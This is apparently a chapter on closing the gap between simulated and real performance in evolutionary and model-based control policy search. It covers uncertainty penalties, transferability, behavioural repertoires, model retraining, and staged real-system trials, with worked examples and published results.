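The system $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$ with the policy $u_t=-k\,x_t$ shows what a penalty can do. The model has $a=0.95$, the real system has $a=1.05$, and doing nothing ($k=0$) costs 10.2 on the model but 1,273 in reality. Suppose the data leave $a$ uncertain by 0.1. The prediction of the next state is then uncertain by $0.1\,|x_t|$, and the penalised cost over 50 steps is

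$$C(k)+\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{49}0.1\,|x_t|$$

Under $k=0$, which does nothing, the state shrinks slowly on the model, so the uncertainty adds up to 1.85, compared with 0.40 under $k=0.2$. The two policies therefore score $10.2+1.85\lambda$ and $11.4+0.40\lambda$, where lower is better. $k=0$ scores better when $\lambda$ is below about 0.85, and $k=0.2$ scores better above that.

A search over all values of $k$ finds these policies:

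| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Chosen $k$ | Cost on the real system | Cost if $a$ were 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 46 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 36 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 22 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 17 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 25 | 19.5 |

A penalty weight of 1 corrects the choice between the two policies but barely improves the best one. A weight of 20 comes close to the best possible real cost. At 100, the controller corrects too strongly, and the penalty would have tripled the cost without any benefit if the model had been right.

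The penalty works here because the policy with the larger gap, $k=0$, also has more uncertainty. If the estimate from the data had been $a=0.95$ with no uncertainty, the penalty would have been zero for every policy.

### Black-DROPS

Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues (2017), in *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics*, combined an evolutionary search with an uncertain model. Their method, Black-DROPS, works as follows:

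1. Run the robot for one episode with random actions.
2. Fit one Gaussian process per state variable to all the transitions recorded so far. If the reward function is unknown, fit another to the rewards.
3. Search for the best policy weights with CMA-ES, the method that Ha and Schmidhuber used in their Doom model. Each candidate gets a rollout in which the program draws every next state from the distribution that the Gaussian processes predict.
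4. Run the winner on the robot, add the new data and go back to step 2.

A single random rollout gives a noisy score, but CMA-ES can tolerate noise. It only uses the scores to pick out the better group of candidates, then averages their weights, which limits the influence of a lucky candidate. In each generation the program also rescores some candidates and counts how many change rank. If too many do, it spreads the next candidates further apart, which makes the real differences between them larger relative to the noise. The wider steps also help the search leave regions where the model is uncertain.

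Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Each episode lasted four seconds. They compared it with a version that used only the mean prediction and with *PILCO*, an earlier method that also uses Gaussian processes but improves the policy by calculating gradients. The table shows how many of 120 runs found a working policy, given at most 15 episodes:

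| Method | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Black-DROPS, neural policy | 100% | 93.3% |
| Same, mean prediction only | 100% | 90.0% |
| Black-DROPS, Gaussian process policy | 100% | 90.8% |
| Same, mean prediction only | 100% | 85.0% |
| PILCO | 89.2% | 92.5% |

On the cart and pole, using the variance led to four more successful runs out of 120 with one kind of policy and seven more with the other. These differences could be due to chance. The mean-only versions also needed more episodes there and varied more. On the pendulum, using the variance made no difference, probably because one or two episodes were enough to learn an almost perfect model.

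The third test used a real arm with four joints, which had to reach a point without being given the reward function. Over ten runs, Black-DROPS typically found a working policy within five episodes, or 20 seconds of movement, while the mean-only version needed about six episodes. Black-DROPS reached high-quality policies after six episodes, and the mean-only version after eight or nine. *Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) reports that leading model-free methods need more than 500 seconds of interaction on the cart-pole swing-up, while PILCO and Black-DROPS need less than 20.

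The drawback is the computing time. Eight episodes of the cart-pole task took about 25 minutes on 12 processor cores, and each episode required around 64 million Gaussian process predictions. At 40 steps per rollout, that is over 300,000 simulated rollouts for every real one.

Black-DROPS averages the reward over the model's uncertainty, which can have the opposite effect to penalising uncertainty. Its reward falls off with the distance $x$ from the target, roughly as $e^{-x^2/(2\times0.25^2)}$. If the model predicts a state exactly on target, an uncertainty of 0.25 lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.71. If it predicts a state 0.75 away, the same uncertainty raises the expected reward from 0.011 to 0.075, because some of the possible states are nearer the target. Averaging can therefore favour uncertain policies early in the search, when no policy gets close. This is useful if the next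 step is a real trial that will correct the model, but risky if the best policy will be used without further testing.

The method also assumes that the model's errors average to zero for every policy. An error shared by all the draws violates this assumption.

The method of Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues treats the policy as a black box and needs only a ranking of candidate policies. They didn't evolve equations, but a genetic programming system could score its trees the same way.

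### Measured gaps in learned models

In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) made the search favour uncertainty to encourage exploration, since real data would later correct any overestimates. They trained neural policies to balance an inverted pendulum inside an ensemble of models. At each step, their program took the highest reward that any model predicted and the most promising next state.

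With ten members, the policies earned high rewards in the model but close to zero in the actual environment, which was itself a simulation. The program chose the least accurate members most often because their predictions strayed furthest from the average and so were most often the best available, which is the optimiser's curse within a single rollout. It needed an average of 5,850 steps of data from the actual environment to solve the task with ten members, but only 2,000 with three. Excluding members whose predicted returns were far from the average reduced the number of steps for ten members to about 3,300.

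The experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be in an ordinary search, which doesn't pick the model that gives the policy the highest score at every step. Yu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training policies on fixed recordings, with and without their penalty. The penalty improved the average result on 11 of 12 standard data sets. In a further test, the recordings showed a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The policy scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run.

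Other models have produced only small gaps between predicted and actual returns. Spieler and Behnke found the differences "quite small" on the *acrobot*, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, although this version of their method had no uncertainty penalty. They suggest that errors had little time to build up because the controller looked only 15 steps ahead and planned again from the real state after every action.

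The measurement covers one task with three trained models, and Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate. The controller also averaged only 147 points out of 1,000 on the acrobot, so even a small gap in points could be a large share of its score. Replanning alone is not enough, since Hein and colleagues' cart-pole planner still had a poor true score, and an evolved equation scored on complete rollouts has neither safeguard.

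### The cost of caution

A penalty can't distinguish a policy that exploits the model from one that has found something good in a region with little data. The resulting loss in performance can be large, as in one of Yu and colleagues' data sets. A simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards, and half of its recordings came from a fully trained policy. Copying the recorded actions scored 112, where 100 is expert level. Training in the model scored 56 without the penalty and 24 with it. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes failure to match expert behaviour in the training data as a common weakness of MOPO.

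Spieler and Behnke report a more recent case. They added an uncertainty penalty to two existing planners, TD-MPC2 and BMPC, after training, and tested them on eight tasks with a simulated humanoid. One task, Reach, has much higher scores than the others, so it is shown separately:

| Planner | Reach | Average of the other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 5,037 | 150 |
| TD-MPC2 with penalty | 399 | 133 |
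| BMPC | 4,125 | 289 |
| BMPC with penalty | 2,279 | 370 |

The same penalty weight reduced TD-MPC2's score on Reach to almost zero and improved BMPC's average on the other seven tasks by more than a quarter. Spieler and Behnke don't establish the cause. The penalty formula may have contributed, because it multiplies the average predicted return by the spread of the predictions. If all rewards in a task are ten times as large, the penalty becomes a hundred times as large, so with a weight that suits most tasks, the penalty can still outweigh the reward in a task with high scores.

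A designer can avoid some of this by checking the uncertainty estimate before the search. The predicted uncertainty should be about as large as the actual error on recorded runs that the model wasn't trained on, preferably runs from a different controller. Yu and colleagues advise a larger weight if the estimate is too low and a smaller one if it is much too high.

Genetic programming also lets the designer choose the weight $\lambda$ after the search. The search can treat total uncertainty as another objective, alongside model fitness and complexity, and return the best policies at each level of uncertainty. These include the policy with the best penalised score for any $\lambda$. If requiring low uncertainty hardly lowers the model score, there is little reason to accept a riskier policy. If the score drops steeply, the best scores depend on states and actions that the recordings barely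 cover, and new data would be most useful there.

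## Spending a few real trials during evolution

Uncertainty estimates show where there is little recorded data, but they don't reveal errors that all the models share. A run on the real system can expose those errors too. A designer who has ten or twenty real trials and saves them all for the winning policy will discover an exploit of the model only after the search has ended. Trials made during the search can show which simulated behaviours to trust, supply data for correcting the model, or identify which policies from a large prepared collection work on the real system.

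### Learning where the simulator fails

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed the *transferability approach*, which leaves the simulator as it is and uses real trials to learn which simulated runs are realistic. *Crossing the Reality Gap* explains it with a small four-legged robot whose gait depends on only two numbers, $p_1$ and $p_2$, each between 0 and 1. The target angle of motor $i$ at time $t$ is

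$$\alpha_i(t)=75^\circ\,\big[d_i\,p_1-p_2\sin(2\pi t-\phi_i)\big]$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, and $\phi_i$ puts the lower motor of each leg a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. The robot's posture depends on $p_1$, and the size of its leg movements on $p_2$. Fitness is the distance walked in ten seconds.

Across ten searches in simulation, the best gait from each covered 1,294 mm on average. On the robot, the same gaits averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some transferred much better than others. The researchers blame slipping feet, which contact models represent poorly, and gaits that keep the robot off balance, which lets small errors grow.

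With only two parameters, they could map the whole range of gaits. They ran 5,500 trials on the robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in simulation, then interpolated between them. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. One group of gaits scored highly in simulation and very badly on the robot. But many others covered more than 900 mm, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, and looked much the same in simulation and reality. The simulator was accurate enough for these gaits, so the search only had to stay among them.

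A *transferability function* maps a description of a policy to a score for how closely its simulated behaviour matches its real behaviour. Measuring this score for every policy would take far too many trials, so the method estimates it from about ten:

1. Run a gait on the robot and measure how far its path differs from the simulated path.
2. Describe each gait by three numbers from its simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
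3. Predict the path difference of every untested gait from those of the tested gaits, giving more weight to tested gaits with similar descriptions.
4. Evolve a population of 40 gaits for 20 generations with two objectives, a long simulated distance and a small predicted path difference.
5. Test the gait that differs most from the rest of the population on the robot, add the result to the data and return to step 3.
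6. After 200 generations, choose the fittest gait whose predicted transferability is above a limit that the designer sets.

The prediction in step 3 is a weighted average. Suppose that one tested gait had a path difference of 0.1 and another had 0.9, and that a new gait's description is one unit away from the first and three units from the second. With weights of one over the squared distance, the prediction is

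$$\frac{0.1\times1+0.9\times\tfrac19}{1+\tfrac19}=0.18$$

This average is never higher than the worst tested value. A new kind of exploit, far from every tested gait, gets a prediction near the plain average, which may be good enough for it to survive. Testing the most unusual gait in the population helps find such cases.

In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2013) report that, after 11 real tests, the chosen gait covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres on the robot. They also report 200,000 simulated runs, but 40 gaits over 200 generations make only 8,000, so the result may come from a longer version of the search.

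The researchers compared the approach with several other ways to use real tests, running each at least ten times. One evolved gaits directly on the robot, testing four gaits in each of five generations, for a total of 20 tests. Another evolved gaits in simulation and then improved the winner through ten steps of local search on the robot. They also tried two fitness surrogates, which predicted the real distance from a few tests without using the simulator.

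The transferability approach produced the fastest gaits on the robot, by a statistically significant margin. Local search improved the gait that had won in simulation, but that gait remained much slower, possibly because small changes to a gait from the wrong part of the map leave it in that part. The surrogates did better than simulation alone but not significantly better than direct evolution. The transferability approach still did not find the best gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm both in simulation and on the robot.

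This was an easy problem, with two parameters and many good solutions. Cully and Mouret list later successes with six-legged and two-legged robots, each of which needed at most 25 real tests.

### Is it easier to learn the limits than to correct the simulator?

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis argue that learning a simulator's limits is easier than correcting it. If a simulator has no aerodynamics, adjusting masses or friction will not add them, and twenty experiments are too few to learn them. But a simple rule can often identify runs that depend on the missing effect. For example, if a simulated robot's body rises above a certain height, the program can reject the gait without knowing how the real robot would move.

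The quadruped experiment doesn't test this claim, because none of the other methods corrected the simulator. The surrogates had to learn the real fitness from a few tests without any physics, so their poor results show that the simulator contained useful information. A fairer comparison would include a method that learns the difference between simulated and real fitness and adds it to the simulated score. This method also requires no knowledge of aerodynamics, and it would show whether the simulator scores an unrealistic run too high or too low. A path difference treats both cases the same, so it penalises gaits that do better on the robot than in simulation.

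Fixing the simulator is easier if the error is in a single known constant. In the one-number system from the section on ranking errors, the model had $a=0.95$ where the real system had $a=1.05$. One real step without noise gives the right value, and the search can then find the best policy. Learning the model's limits would favour stronger corrections, because they shrink the model's error, but it wouldn't show how strong they should be.

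The argument is therefore convincing for effects that the simulator can't represent, as long as some good policies don't depend on those effects. If the best real gait requires the feet to slip, a search that avoids slipping can't find it.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis would like simulators to give a confidence estimate with every score. One way is to repeat each run with different settings, such as friction levels, and measure how much the scores vary. They also suggest a shared database where users of the same simulator record their real results, so that each group would need fewer tests of its own.

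### Correcting the simulator

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson published a method that infers a robot's body plan from its movements. Their four-legged robot had eight motors and two tilt sensors. The program made the robot perform a random action and searched for 15 body models that could explain the sensor readings. It then looked for a new action for which the models' predictions differed most, had the robot perform it, and revised the models. After 16 actions, it evolved a gait on the best model.

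Choosing actions by disagreement made better use of the trials than choosing them at random. In 30 repetitions, the method found the correct layout of the body 13 times, compared with 7 and 8 times for two versions that used random actions and about the same computing time. After the researchers shortened one leg to 9.7 cm, the method's estimate of the new length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions.

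Gaits evolved on a model found this way consistently moved the real robot forwards, although not by the predicted distance. The model was chosen from 30 repetitions of 16 physical actions each, 480 in total. It was the best model from the repetition whose candidate models agreed most, so the gaits' success doesn't show that 16 actions are usually enough.

*Back to Reality*, a method by Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar, instead adjusts the simulator until policies score about the same in simulation as on the robot. It needs only a fitness measurement from each trial. But fitness is a single number that many different errors can produce, so a recorded path is usually more informative.

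A change to the one-number system shows what can go wrong even with a full recording. Suppose that the real machine delivers only 70 percent of each correction,

$$x_{t+1}=1.05\,x_t+0.7\,u_t$$

while the model is still $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$, with $a$ as its only adjustable constant. The designer finds the policy $u_t=-k\,x_t$ with the lowest cost on the model, runs it once on the machine, adjusts $a$ to fit that run exactly, and searches again:

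| Real trials so far | Fitted $a$ | Chosen $k$ | Cost on the model | Cost on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.058 | 6.5 | 110 |
| 1 | 1.067 | 0.178 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.231 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 1.119 | 0.256 | 29.7 | 31.3 |
| Many | 1.134 | 0.278 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

The first trial leads to a policy almost as good as the best possible one ($k=0.186$). Every later round makes the policy slightly worse, and the process ends at a policy with a fitness gap of zero, although a better policy exists. The model gives the right cost for the current policy but the wrong cost for nearby policies, because it represents the weak motor as a less stable system.

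A physical constant shouldn't depend on which policy is running, so the changes in the fitted value of $a$ probably mean that the model lacks something. If the designer also fitted the motor's strength, the first two trials would determine both constants exactly.

### Retraining a learned model on the newest policy

With a learned model, the designer can add each real run to the training data and refit the model, as Black-DROPS did after each episode with the real arm.

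A policy's real runs are good training data because, when the policy exploits a wrong prediction to score well, the run records what happens in the situation the model got wrong. In the pole example, the recordings didn't determine how strongly a push affects the pole, so the policy that never pushes could get an excellent score. When the designer runs this policy on the real pole from a slight lean, the pole falls, and only the model with the true effect of a push fits the new run.

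Most exploits take more than one trial to repair. After the model's first serious error, the real run and the simulated run go through different states. The new data correct the prediction where the two runs separated, but not the wrong predictions that the simulated run relied on later. Another policy may reach the states where the model is still wrong by a different route. Refitting a neural network can also change its predictions for states that the new data don't cover, which may create new errors.

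The search then returns the policy that scores best on the repaired model. Suppose the best policy without an exploit scores 90 on the model, and four policies with unrelated exploits score 100, 110, 120 and 130. If each trial removes one exploit and creates no others, the designer needs four trials before the search returns the policy that scores 90.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) measures both the benefit and the limits of retraining the model. The system is a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. A neural policy trained by reinforcement learning inside a learned model of the game, in rollouts of 1,400 steps. It then played the real game against the policy supplied with the game. The newest policy kept playing real games during training. The hundred most recent of these games supplied a quarter of each batch of the model's training data,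 and older recordings supplied the rest.

The original model predicted about the right number of tower falls on recordings like those it was trained on. In games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number. The retrained model predicted 1.16 times the real number in the same games, which were not in either model's training data. Its error in the heroes' positions after 200 steps was also less than half the original model's.

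To measure the effect of this repair, Kieto froze both models and trained policies on each, starting from a policy that won 53 percent of its real games. Training on the original model lowered the real win rate to 49.0 percent, while training on the retrained model raised it to 58.2 percent. The difference of 9.2 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 14.7, based on two training runs per model.

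Retraining alone did not stop exploitation. In two runs with continual retraining, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within a few updates. The policy was learning to avoid fights, because the model gave too much reward for safe play and the reward function penalised deaths. The reward inside the model had a correlation of only 0.23 with the real results, compared with above 0.8 for the numbers of kills and deaths in real games.

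Kieto stopped the collapse by dropping the penalty for deaths and adding one for moving too far from an *anchor*, the policy with the best real results so far. A new policy replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more games than the anchor did out of 300 real games. In a separate comparison, with one run per change, the anchor prevented the collapse, while removing the death penalty only delayed it. The final policy won 70.2 percent of 600 games not used to choose it.

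An evolutionary search could use the same idea by starting each round from the best policy tested so far on the real system. It could also limit how much a candidate's actions differ from that policy's actions in recorded states.

The retrained model still predicted only 42 percent of the real hero deaths, and the final policy played recklessly, losing 3.3 heroes for every one it killed. Kieto suspects that the policy learned this recklessness from the model but has not yet tested this by correcting the model's death predictions. All the wins came from one side of the map, though the game's own policy also never won from the other side when it played itself.

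The project used a large number of real games, about 46,000, including around 38,000 to choose between policies. Kieto suggests that counting kills and deaths in a few games could replace most of these 38,000, because the two counts closely follow the share of wins. On a real machine, the designer could similarly record a policy's behaviour as well as its score, because a few trials may reveal a change in behaviour before the scores clearly differ.

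### Choosing from a prepared repertoire

Real trials can also come after the search, if the search has produced many different policies. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used this approach in *Robots that can adapt like animals* to get a damaged six-legged robot walking again. Their simulator modelled the intact robot, so the damage added to the usual errors in its scores.

The researchers sorted gaits into a grid by the share of time each leg touched the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. With six legs, that gives 15,625 cells. The search simulated millions of gaits, each defined by 36 numbers, and kept the fastest one it found for each cell. The finished *repertoire* contained about 13,000 gaits.

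An ordinary search would have kept mostly gaits related to the highest scorer, which could all share one exploit. In the repertoire, a gait competes only with others that use the legs in the same way, so one that relies on an exploit can't replace gaits that use the legs differently.

The program then used *Bayesian optimisation* to choose which gaits to try on the robot. This method predicts the result of every possible trial, chooses one that looks either promising or informative, and updates its predictions after each result. The predictions start from the simulated speeds. If the robot has tested a single gait $y$, and measurement noise is negligible, the predicted speed of another gait $x$ is

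$$\hat v(x)=v_{\text{sim}}(x)+s(x,y)\,\big[v_{\text{real}}(y)-v_{\text{sim}}(y)\big]$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the similarity of the two gaits, between 0 and 1. Suppose that gaits A, B and C have simulated speeds of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.30 metres per second. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.10, which is 0.30 less than predicted. If B has a similarity of 0.8 to A, its prediction drops by 0.24 to 0.14. If C has a similarity of 0.1, its prediction drops by only 0.03 to 0.27, so C is next. One failed trial thus lowers the rank of a whole family of gaits.

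The trials stop when a tested gait is faster than 90 percent of the best speed still predicted for any gait. If C reaches 0.26, the program can stop after two trials, because no other gait in this example is predicted to be faster.

Cully and colleagues built eight repertoires and tested each five times in six conditions, making 240 experiments. For comparison, they used a standard hand-designed gait. The table gives median speeds in metres per second:

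| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait from the repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The undamaged robot needed a median of 3 trials. In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median was 8 trials, or about a minute, and 90 percent of the experiments took between 3 and 16 trials. Bayesian optimisation found no working gait when the researchers applied it directly to the 36 numbers that define a gait, without a repertoire.

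The comparison with the hand-designed gait somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since nobody adapted that gait to the damage. But the speeds themselves show that a repertoire built with an inaccurate simulator can contain good policies, and that a few trials can be enough to find them. The method can't find a good policy that isn't in the repertoire, and the robot has to survive the failed trials.

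Genetic programming usually returns a list of equations sorted by complexity, which is a poor repertoire because neighbouring equations often behave alike. A better repertoire would arrange the equations in a grid by how they behave. For the cart and pole, the axes could be the average force and the distance the cart travels.

A designer can also use some of the real trials while building the repertoire. Cully and Mouret evolved several hundred gaits that take a six-legged robot to different places, and compared each gait with its neighbours on quality and predicted transferability. This took a few dozen short tests on the robot.

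### Repairing a model from human judgements

If the real system is unavailable, people may still be able to spot some of the model's errors. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose to show someone two transitions predicted by a learned model and ask which is more realistic. Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two transitions. The method treats

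$$P(A\text{ is more realistic})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\ell_B-\ell_A}}$$

as the model's prediction of the answer, and trains the model to predict the answers correctly. This raises the probability of realistic transitions and lowers that of unrealistic ones.

A person comparing simulated runs has to be asked which one is more realistic. If asked which is better, they may choose a run in which the robot reaches its goal sooner because the model lets it pass through a wall, and that choice would reinforce the exploit.

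RENEW's questions are mostly about states where the models in an ensemble disagree. In simulated mazes of four sizes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 84–88 percent to 94–97 percent. The same number of questions about randomly chosen states raised it to 90–93 percent. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW made the model more accurate, while questions about random states made it less accurate.

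These answers came from a program that knew the true transitions, so the experiments don't show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy of the repaired models but not the performance of policies trained on them. People can easily spot a robot passing through a wall, but they probably wouldn't notice friction that is 20 percent too low. Because the questions depend on disagreement between the models, RENEW tends to miss errors that all the models share.

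Real data, where available, are far more efficient than answers. Without the targeted questions, training a model from scratch took around a million answers to match the accuracy gained from 1,000 real transitions, which take 25 seconds to record on the cart and pole.

### Matching the method to the budget and the error

The numbers of trials in this table come from the experiments above, so they are only a rough guide for other systems:

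| Type of model error | Real trials | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A few wrong constants, such as masses or friction | 1 to 20 | Refit the constants, using trials on which candidate models disagree |
| A missing effect that good policies can avoid | 10 to 25 | Learn the simulator's limits and evolve within them |
| Damage or other changes after the search | 3 to 20 | Prepare a varied repertoire and search it on the machine |
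| Too little data where the new policies go | About 5 for a simple arm, thousands for a complex game | Retrain on the newest policy's runs and keep an anchor |
| Obvious impossibilities, with no access to the system | None | Ask people which predictions are realistic, though this is untested with real people |

With a hand-built simulator and no real trials, adding noise and variation is the better choice.

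If the type of error is unknown, the designer can start with three real runs of policies that behave very differently, and fit the simulator's constants to all three at once. If one set of constants reproduces every run, the designer should correct the simulator and search again. If each run needs different constants, the simulator probably lacks an effect. The designer should then add that effect if it is easy to identify, and otherwise learn the simulator's limits or build a repertoire. For a learned model, the equivalent test is to retrain on two of the runs and predict the third. If the prediction is good, the designer can keep retraining, but otherwise the model needs more varied data first. The winning policy will still need a final test, so the designer should reserve real trials for it before choosing a method.

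## Deciding whether the winning policy can be used

When evolution ends, the designer has a short list of policies whose model scores are probably too high. To narrow the list, the designer can rescore the policies on another model, compare the states they visit with the recorded data, change the test conditions, read the equations, and finally run the best candidate on the real system. The first four checks can reject a policy without running it on the real system, but only the fifth can show that a policy works.

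### Rescoring the finalists on another model

The second model should have played no part in the search. How much of an exploit it exposes depends on how similar the two models' errors are. Suppose that the errors in a policy's score have the same spread on both models and a correlation of $c$. If the winner's score is too high by $e$ on the first model, it is too high by about $ce$ on the second, so the designer sees a drop of only

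$$(1-c)\,e$$

For the best of a thousand equally good policies, $e$ averages $3.2s$, where $s$ is the spread of the errors. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the average score drops by this full amount on the second model. With $c=0.8$, it drops by only $0.64s$ and is still $2.56s$ too high.

Training both models on the same data pushes $c$ towards 1, because both inherit its gaps and sensor faults. Splitting one controller's recordings in half doesn't prevent this, as happened with the pole model without an action term. The designer can instead record new data with a different controller or with random pushes, or use a different kind of model for the second one, such as a physics simulator if evolution used a neural network. Even then, the two models may share an error if their friction values come from the same measurement.

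The check also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each choice based on the second model's scores tends to favour policies that benefit from that model's errors. Kieto reports this effect with real games. The policy that scored best on the 60 games played after every update won 45 percent of them, but only 34 percent of games that had influenced no decision. The gap was smaller on a set of 300 games used less often, where the final policy won 74 percent, against 70 percent on untouched games. It is safest to use the second model only once, to score a handful of finalists.

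### Comparing the policy's states with the data

The distance measure described earlier, from each simulated state and action to the nearest recorded pair, is also useful for judging finalists. An experiment in *WorldGym* (2025) shows why a high score far from the data deserves suspicion. Its learned model generates video of a robot's surroundings from the robot's actions, and a vision-language model judges whether the robot completed its task. In this experiment, another simulator, LIBERO, served as the "real" system. The researchers scored a policy that had supplied part of the training data, then added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions:

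| Policy | True success rate | Success rate on the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original (plain average over four groups of tasks) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The model ranks the three noisy policies correctly, but it ranks the best of them above the original, which in reality succeeds about seven times as often. The standard error of the 0.50 is 0.15, so the reversal may be due to chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for why the original's lead of 58 percentage points disappears. According to *WorldGym*, the model is more likely to falsely predict success when the actions are unlike those in its training data.

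A practical cut-off is the distance that 95 percent of held-out recordings stay within. A finalist that earns its reward inside this limit may still have an inaccurate score, because the model can also be wrong about familiar states.

Once a few real runs of the policy exist, the designer can check whether the model predicts them more accurately than assuming that nothing changes. Kieto's original model failed this test. After 200 steps in the final policy's games, its average error in the heroes' health was 127.5 points, compared with 104.9 for assuming no change.

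### Changing the model and the start states

The next check is to rerun the finalists with the model's parameters set to other plausible values. In the one-number system from the section on ranking errors, $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$ with $u_t=-k\,x_t$, the search used a model with $a=0.95$ and chose $k=0.058$. Here are the costs of that policy and a more cautious one for other values of $a$:

| Value of $a$ | Cost with $k=0.058$ | Cost with $k=0.153$ |
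|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.95 (the model) | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| 1.00 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 1.05 | 46 | 17 |
| 1.10 | 938 | 32 |

The designer doesn't know that the true value of $a$ is 1.05. But the table shows that the policy that scored best on the model loses its lead if $a$ is only 0.05 higher than assumed. An increase of 0.15 multiplies that policy's cost by more than 140, and the cautious policy's by only three and a half. Unless the designer can rule out values above 1, the cautious policy is the better choice.

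The policy should also be tested from start states not used in the search, for example with the pole leaning further or already falling. For learned models, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) recommends varying the length of the rollouts and counting physically impossible transitions, such as one object passing through another. A policy whose score depends on such transitions should be rejected.

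Changing the model's parameters can't show how the policy would perform under an effect that the model lacks. The designer can test some missing effects without changing the model, for instance by giving the policy sensor readings that are one step old to see how sensitive it is to delay. These tests will still miss effects the designer doesn't know about, such as a valve that sticks only when hot.

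### Reading the equation

Hein and Labisch argue that process experts can spot contradictions and implausible behaviour in a short equation. Familiar terms make this easier. In a 2002 survey they cite, which covered more than 11,000 industrial controllers, 97 percent of the regulatory controllers had a PID structure, so many engineers are used to terms for an error and its rate of change.

An engineer can check whether each term acts in the right direction, whether a denominator can reach zero, and whether the equation omits a sensor that ought to matter. Simple algebra can also show what happens in a situation that the search never scored. In Hein and Labisch's reactor, suppose the reaction has stopped giving off heat and the PID controller can hold the tank at any setpoint it receives. The rate term in their equation is then zero, and the actual temperature $T$ settles where $T=S+(S-T)-6.5$,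 where $S$ is the intended temperature. This gives $T=S-3.25$, so the tank would stay 3.25 kelvin too cold, unless that temperature is below the setpoint's lower limit. An engineer who sees this can switch the equation off when the reaction ends.

Engineers learn much less about how well a policy works by reading it. The equations $u=-0.058x$ and $u=-0.153x$ both push against the deviation. Engineers can't tell from them that the first is close to failure on the real system, because that depends on $a$, which appears in neither equation. Engineers may also share the model's errors. If they wrongly assume that the system returns to zero by itself, they will find the weaker correction reasonable. The policies that pass this check may be simple, but the evidence that simple equations outperform networks on the real system is mixed.

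### Trials on the real system

The designer can increase the policy's control over the machine in stages:

1. The existing controller keeps running the machine while the policy only computes what it would do. This exposes wrong units, late sensor readings and absurd commands, but not the effects of the policy's actions.
2. The policy takes control for short runs from easy start states, with tight limits on its actions and a *fallback controller* ready to take over.
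3. The policy completes full runs under the conditions of normal use, alternating with the existing controller so that changes in the weather or the raw materials affect both.

Hein and Labisch kept the PID controller for reasons of safety and acceptance. If the equation performs badly, the operator can fall back on sending the intended temperature straight to the PID controller.

The fallback has to take over while it can still recover. In the invented pole example, the motion was $\ddot\theta=12\theta-1.5a$. If the fallback can push with a force of at most 2, it can save the pole only while

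$$\left|\theta+\frac{\dot\theta}{\sqrt{12}}\right|<\frac{1.5\times2}{12}=0.25$$

A pole at rest can be recovered at 0.2 radians. A pole that leans 0.1 radians but is falling at 0.6 radians per second cannot, because the left side of the formula is 0.27. A rule based on the angle alone would react too late. Since the formula comes from a model, the designer should have the fallback take over well before this limit, and should first test the fallback on the machine.

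The designer should also decide before the trials how many runs there will be, what ends them early and what result counts as a pass. Suppose the new policy and the old controller are equally good, and each of 20 paired runs has one winner. The new policy has a 25 percent chance of finishing at least three wins ahead. If the designer can stop as soon as the new policy is three wins ahead, that chance doubles to 50 percent.

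Kieto's training loop had a fixed rule of this kind, which restarted training from the best policy so far if three evaluations in a row fell to half that policy's wins. The rule still missed a late decline in performance. On a machine that can be damaged, a single breach of a safety limit should end the run.

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a policy is reliable. If a policy completes 10 independent runs without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 30 such runs the upper limit is about 10 percent, and after 300 it is about 1 percent. These limits apply only to the conditions tested. If the policy fails and the designer uses the new data to evolve another, the next winner needs its own trials.

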